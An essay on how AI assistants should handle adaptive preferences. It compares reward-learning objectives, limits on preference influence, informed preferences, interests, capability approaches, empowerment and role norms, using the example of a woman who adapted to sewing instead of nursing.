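Designers who go back to what she wanted as a child may still serve her badly, because an old ambition can be a poor guide even if no constraint ever distorted it. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A machine that maximizes his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, though he now scores every step at −10.

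**Natural shifts reward** lets preferences develop, but only as they would have done without the machine. It maximizes the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | machine does nothing) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

If the woman would have gone on preferring sewing, the result is the same as with initial reward. Suppose instead that she would have come to want nursing anyway with probability p, perhaps because a training college was opening nearby. Helping her then scores −100(1 − p) + 100p at each step, and leaving her alone scores 10(1 − p) − 100p. Helping scores higher only if p is above about 0.35. With this objective, the machine helps people whose circumstances were likely to change their minds anyway and abandons those whose deprivation was most entrenched. The word "natural" also fits poorly, because the baseline includes her family's poverty.

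**Privileged reward** scores everything by one reward function, θ*, which the designers consider correct. The machine always helps the woman if they choose the preferences she has when she wants to be a nurse, and never helps if they choose her adapted preferences. With the scores in the table, only this option of the four can override her adaptation, but it does so because the designers have already decided which preference is right. Carroll and colleagues classify idealization as privileged reward because it chooses the preferences a person would have under better conditions. They also warn that pursuing θ* can move a person away from θ*, as happened to Derek.

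**Unambiguous desirability** avoids that decision. A policy π meets the condition if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the preferences in θ and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the machine picks one that it cannot improve for any θ without making it worse for another. In a case where this works well, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would be better off in either career than stuck, whichever of the three sets of preferences does the scoring, so the machine may encourage either one.

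It does not work for the woman. Each step of help loses her 110 points by her adapted preferences, so every policy that includes any help fails, and the machine does nothing. Adding the preferences of more possible selves would not change this, because each addition is one more condition that a policy has to meet.

The result depends on how she adapted. Suppose she has stopped wanting nursing but doesn't dislike the idea, and scores help at 10, the same as being left alone. Helping her is then no worse by her adapted preferences and much better by the others, so the machine helps. Unambiguous desirability can therefore restore an option that someone has become indifferent to, but not one that she has learned to dislike, as the fox did.

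Carroll and colleagues trace the idea to a debate about nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected that manipulation can produce that favorable judgment, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after. Paul and Sunstein's test would allow the machine to help the woman but also to convert Bob, while Pettigrew's would allow neither.

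Meta-preferences might distinguish the two cases, if Bob objects to being converted by propaganda and the woman doesn't object to being changed by work experience. The model can't express these meta-preferences directly, because R_θ scores actions and states but not changes from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing reward functions to score such changes. But then the woman's adapted reward function would score her move away from adaptation, and the obedient wife's would presumably score such a move very low.

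### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, a paper for a workshop on machine ethics, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this model. They object that a machine guided by unambiguous desirability would usually have to do nothing, and they think that machines cannot avoid influencing preferences anyway. Their machine tries to improve a person's well-being over time, which includes objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. It must do so within limits on how it may change her. They call these limits meta-preferences, although designers would set them and the person might not agree with them.

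When a person's preferences change, the machine should meet five conditions. It should not create too much conflict among her urges, goals, commitments and values. She should endorse the course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end. The machine should not shift her preferences too far or too fast. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should preserve or expand her options.

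The first two limits do little for someone who has adapted. Adaptation tends to remove inner conflict, so helping the woman toward nursing may create some, and she might look back with approval on either life. The limit on false beliefs is more useful if she dislikes nursing because of something untrue she heard about it, since Kanwal and Tran say the machine may also correct such errors where the evidence is reliable. The fifth limit is the most promising. Choices alone cannot show whether her preference is adapted, so a well-designed machine should be uncertain what she would want with more options, which is a reason to give her more. However, if a machine treated a thousand choices of sewing as conclusive, it would not be uncertain, and the fifth limit would not apply. The fifth is also the only limit for which the paper gives no formal constraint.

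The limit on influence compares her expected preferences under the machine's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀. At each step t the difference is

Δₜ = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where d measures distance. No single Δₜ may exceed a maximum, and their sum must stay within a budget B. If π₀ is to do nothing, the limit restricts how far the machine can move the woman away from her adapted preference. Kanwal and Tran concede that such a baseline is "insufficient" where existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination, and that protecting a person's agency may then require intervention. They also allow the baseline to vary, so that in education it might be what a human tutor would do. If the baseline for the woman were a life in which she could always have trained as a nurse, leaving her alone could exceed the budget, and the same limit would require the machine to act.

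## Should the machine aim at informed preferences, interests or capabilities instead?

Someone has to decide that the woman should always have had the option to train as a nurse, because that baseline does not come from her preferences. If designers must make such judgments anyway, they could give the machine a target other than what people currently want. Most research has not done this. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

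### Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences

Gabriel compares six things a machine could follow: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He makes three objections to revealed preferences. People want things that harm them, because they don't know the effects, are addicted, or care too little about the future. They also have preferences about how other people live, and some want to see others fail. Finally, their preferences adapt to their circumstances, so someone who has had few chances may want little and "mistakenly believe that this is all they are entitled to hope for". For this reason, he warns about machines that act on data reflecting entrenched discrimination.

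His next candidate is the *informed preference*, what a person would want if rational and fully informed. He thinks this target would avoid many errors and might come closer to what people authentically want. But the machine would have to correct the preferences it observes, so it would no longer be learning from behavior alone. He also follows David Hume in holding that a rational and well-informed person can still want to harm herself or others, which are the first two of his three objections. He does not say whether information would deal with the third, adaptation, though one might expect it to, since he describes adaptation here partly as a mistaken belief.

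### What information can correct

Suppose the woman avoids nursing because she believes that hospitals refuse to train married women. If hospitals do train them, telling her so may be enough to change her preference. But suppose she knows about the free training, the hours and the pay, and still finds the work unappealing because she taught herself long ago to stop wanting it. Then she has no false belief to correct. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences adapted to an oppressive environment are no better informed than the ones they replaced.

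Some philosophers think that being informed about an option includes knowing what it would be like to live it. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) defends accounts in which what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she accurately understood what each option would be like, including how it would feel. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, yet it would be good for him if he would love it. This kind of understanding could help a woman who has too grim a picture of hospital work. It would not necessarily remove an adapted taste, because the account improves only her knowledge and otherwise takes her as she is. She might learn from an accurate forecast that, with her present tastes, she would be miserable on a ward.

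Sobel himself has doubted that anyone could accurately forecast every possible life. Someone who has kissed many times, for instance, can no longer experience a kiss the way a person who had never kissed anyone would. The woman faces a similar obstacle if she tries to imagine what nursing would be like for someone who had always expected to do it.

A stronger form of idealization would ask what she would want if nursing had been open to her from childhood. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch questioned the reasons for idealizing at all. He observed that we check a watch's batteries because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, we would have no such reason. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct them. Enoch suspects that theorists who correct them are adjusting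 the desires to fit answers they already accept.

Sobel replies that a desire based on ignorance is, in a sense, a desire for the option as the person falsely imagines it. Information turns it into a desire for the actual option. He compares this to a blind ice cream tasting, in which the testers clean people's palates between flavors without having decided which flavor should win. Enoch rejects this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

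Sobel's reply seems to me enough to defend adding information, but it does not justify imagining a different childhood for the woman. Her dislike of nursing may be a response to nursing as it really is, and a different childhood would change her tastes without making them more accurate. Designers would also have to choose the childhood. A much wealthier one might leave her wanting servants and expensive clothes, and few people would say the machine should therefore provide them. To include the training but not the servants, designers need a view about which opportunities people ought to have. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Gabriel, go further in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), arguing that even deciding what counts as "full information" takes a judgment that preferences cannot supply.

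Designers could accept all this and treat idealized preferences as a fallible guide to what is good for people. Correcting those preferences would then make sense. But where designers know enough about what is good for people to make the corrections, they could have the machine aim at that good directly.

### Interests

Gabriel's fifth candidate is a machine that follows a person's interests, doing what is best for her "objectively speaking". He mentions health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth, and says people disagree less about these than about which goals are rational. In his view, this approach solves two of the problems he raised, since the machine would not assist in self-harm and would be less likely to harm other people. He does not list adaptation among the solved problems, although it was one of his three objections.

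Aiming at interests solves much of the problem, since the widow in poor health is badly off by this standard whatever she says. However, Gabriel proposes to learn about well-being partly from what people believe contributes to it, and people may not mention what they have stopped hoping for. Researchers can check what people say about their health against death rates and medical examinations, but they have no comparable check for self-worth.

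A second gap is that some preferences do not make anyone worse off by the list. Sewing might keep the woman as healthy, secure and respected as nursing would. A machine that assessed only how her life was going would then detect no problem, even though she never had the choice.

Gabriel moves on from interests for different reasons. Stealing may be in someone's interest without being permissible, and a machine that affects many people has to weigh their interests against each other and decide whose count. He therefore turns to values, so that the machine does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". In practice, he says, it would follow beliefs about value. This could bring back the problem of adaptive preferences, since a society that keeps women out of nursing may well believe that they don't belong there. However, Gabriel would combine people's directions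 with objective constraints rather than simply defer to such beliefs, and he looks for fair ways to choose the principles.

### Capabilities

Capabilities have value even when a person never uses them. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use the standard example of fasting and starving. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the first could eat. Similarly, two women may both be content to sew, though only one could have become a nurse. The capability approach counts the other woman as deprived. It does not infer her welfare from her satisfaction or require anyone to find out whether her preference is adapted.

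Aiming at capabilities avoids the problem that choices cannot show where a preference came from. The machine still has to know what a person can really do. Her choices don't show that either, but there is other evidence, such as fees, laws and distances. Ratti and Graves stress *conversion factors*, the conditions that turn a formal possibility into a real one. These may be personal (being able to read), social (norms about what girls should do) or environmental (distance). If a charity pays for a woman's training but her husband forbids her to attend, she has gained very little.

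London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, put the approach into mathematical form. They write a way of living as

b = f(x; s, c),

where x stands for a person's resources, s for the conditions of her society, c for her own characteristics, and f for how she uses what she has. Q is the set of all the lives she could achieve. A function r scores each life on a set of central capabilities, and a vector θ gives the minimum for each. Her *real freedom* is the set

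Q* = {b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ},

which contains only the lives that meet every minimum. A second function, v, scores lives by her own considered values, which may have several dimensions. M(Q, v) is the set of available lives that no other available life beats, where beating means scoring at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one.

London and Heidari consider an interaction with a person permissible only if it does not empty Q* and, for every life in M, leaves her a life at least as good by her values. A machine gives her meaningful benefit if it improves Q* as measured by r, or M as measured by v. If it only adds something to Q, the benefit is weak, because the addition may be trivial.

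Suppose the central capabilities are health and control over one's environment, each with a minimum of 5. Fieldwork scores 3 and 4, sewing 4 and 6, and nursing 7 and 6. While the woman can only do fieldwork or sew, Q* is empty, because fieldwork falls below both minimums and sewing falls below the one for health. Opening nursing to her gives her one life that meets both. By her adapted values sewing is still best, so M does not change, but her real freedom has improved. She has lost nothing she values, so the machine has met both conditions. Unambiguous desirability, by contrast, would have ruled out help that she disliked.

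The definition as printed needs a small change to give this result. It requires that some new life be better than some life already in Q*, and she had no lives in Q* before. London and Heidari clearly mean to include such cases, since they say the most significant benefits lift people above a minimum they could not reach before.

If sewing were healthier and scored 7 and 6, the same as nursing, she would already be above both minimums. Above the minimums, London and Heidari generally judge benefit by M, and so by her own values. Opening nursing would then give her no meaningful benefit, because she prefers to sew. They treat v as fixed and leave changes in values to later work. Their framework therefore protects her against adaptation up to the minimums. Above them, it relies on something close to informed preferences, with the weakness described above.

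They offer the model as a common vocabulary for developers and ethicists, not as a program for machines to run. Ratti and Graves likewise write for people who design and audit AI tools, particularly in medicine. They suggest asking which central capabilities a tool affects and whether the conversion factors are in place for it to help. They also point out that AI tools make some possibilities visible and obscure others. A job-matching service that learned from the woman's record and showed her only sewing work would restrict her by hiding other jobs, even if she were happy with every listing.

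### Widening options without inferring rewards

A machine might expand what people can do without first learning what they want. Russell writes that a machine uncertain of a person's preferences will generally interfere as little as possible. He adds that even with no information about those preferences, it will take "empowering" actions, which expand the set of actions available to the person.

Suppose the machine estimates a 10% chance that the woman, once nursing is open to her, will come to value it 3 units more than sewing. Otherwise she will go on sewing. By the preferences she would then have, opening nursing is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 units on average, before costs. Even a small chance gives the option some value because she can ignore an open training place, unlike the unwelcome help in the earlier examples. But if the machine were certain that she would always prefer sewing, the option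 would be worth nothing by this calculation.

Another method replaces rewards with a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much her actions can influence what happens next. In a simple world without chance, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about within a given time. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed an assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment instead of guessing her goal. Because it does not learn her preferences, it cannot learn adapted ones. It would count opening nursing to the woman as a gain even if she had chosen sewing a thousand times.

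However, counting outcomes treats every option as equally valuable. With fieldwork and sewing, the woman has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. Adding nursing would raise this to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, while adding six new kinds of sewing would raise it to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A machine that maximized the count would therefore offer her the sewing instead of nursing. London and Heidari's weak benefit has the same fault, and Ratti and Graves note that some additions, such as the capability to become a hitman, do not help people flourish at all. Designers could give important options more weight, or score the machine by how many worthwhile goals a person could reach. Either way, they need something like a list of capabilities to say which options are important.

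### Who draws up the list, and what if she says no?

Aiming at capabilities can be criticized as paternalistic, because a machine that works from a list of the capabilities a good life requires may replace people's own judgment with that of its designers.

Martha Nussbaum replies that the list contains opportunities, which people may refuse: "the choice is theirs". A government should make sure that everyone can eat well, but it should not stop anyone from fasting. London and Heidari also allow for this. Someone who could take time off may find fulfillment in working long hours, and respect for her counts against forcing her to rest. But if she works those hours because she has no alternative, others should put her situation right.

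The reply works well against the charge that a machine would run people's lives, but it doesn't settle who writes the list. Nussbaum names ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. Ratti and Graves read her as allowing others to add to the ten but not to remove any. They also find it unclear where the minimum for each should lie. Sen has preferred to leave the choice to public discussion. People who have adapted would take part in that discussion and might ask for little. Still, asking people what everyone should be able to do is safer than asking what they want for themselves, because they have less to gain by adapting their answer, as with meta-preferences.

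When the woman declines a place on the course, a machine should first check whether she could really have taken it. Her husband may have refused for her, or the bus may stop running before the evening class ends. If the opportunity was real, the machine should accept her answer, even if she would probably have said yes with a different past. It can keep the option open, within reason, in case she changes her mind, but should not keep pressing her.

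London and Heidari's test for justified paternalism supports this restraint. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto the wrong subway train and his friend pulls him off. The pull is justified because the friend knows what the man would choose by his own values, the man doesn't know a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the pull does less harm than the wrong train would. A machine that pushed the woman into nursing would usually fail this test, because it could tell her about the course instead. If she declined with full knowledge and by her own considered values, the test would rule out overriding her, whether or not those values were adapted.

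Offering an option can also do harm. Once the woman can work as a nurse, her family may insist that she do so for the higher wage, and she may no longer be free to sew. London and Heidari's second condition applies here, because she would have lost the life she values most. The machine would have to consider how other people are likely to respond to her new opportunity.

### Norms for a good assistant

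Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that systems that help people over long periods should follow the norms of their social role rather than try to match preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, this means following the ideal of a good assistant, who does not assume that it knows what someone wants, helps her make an informed choice when options are hard to compare, and lets her values develop without manipulating them. They say developers of language models already do something like this. The people who compare two answers usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, and seldom which they would want for themselves.

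An assistant of this kind would still learn that the woman likes sewing, but it would not base all its help on that preference. A school careers adviser who tells girls only about sewing does her job badly even if every girl leaves satisfied, because her role includes telling pupils what is open to them. An assistant under the same norm would mention the nursing course, explain how to apply and help with whichever choice the woman made. It could do this without a theory of her true preferences or a score for each capability.

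But the norms of a role may come from the same society that narrowed her options. For a long time many people would have praised the adviser who sent girls to sew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize that social norms can be oppressive, and want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. They suggest giving the people a system affects most more say in judging harm, partly because these people tend to know most about its effects. They often do, but people who have lived longest with a harm may, as Sen argued, have stopped complaining of it. Their testimony would need to be considered alongside other evidence, such as who falls ill, who finishes school and who can leave a job.
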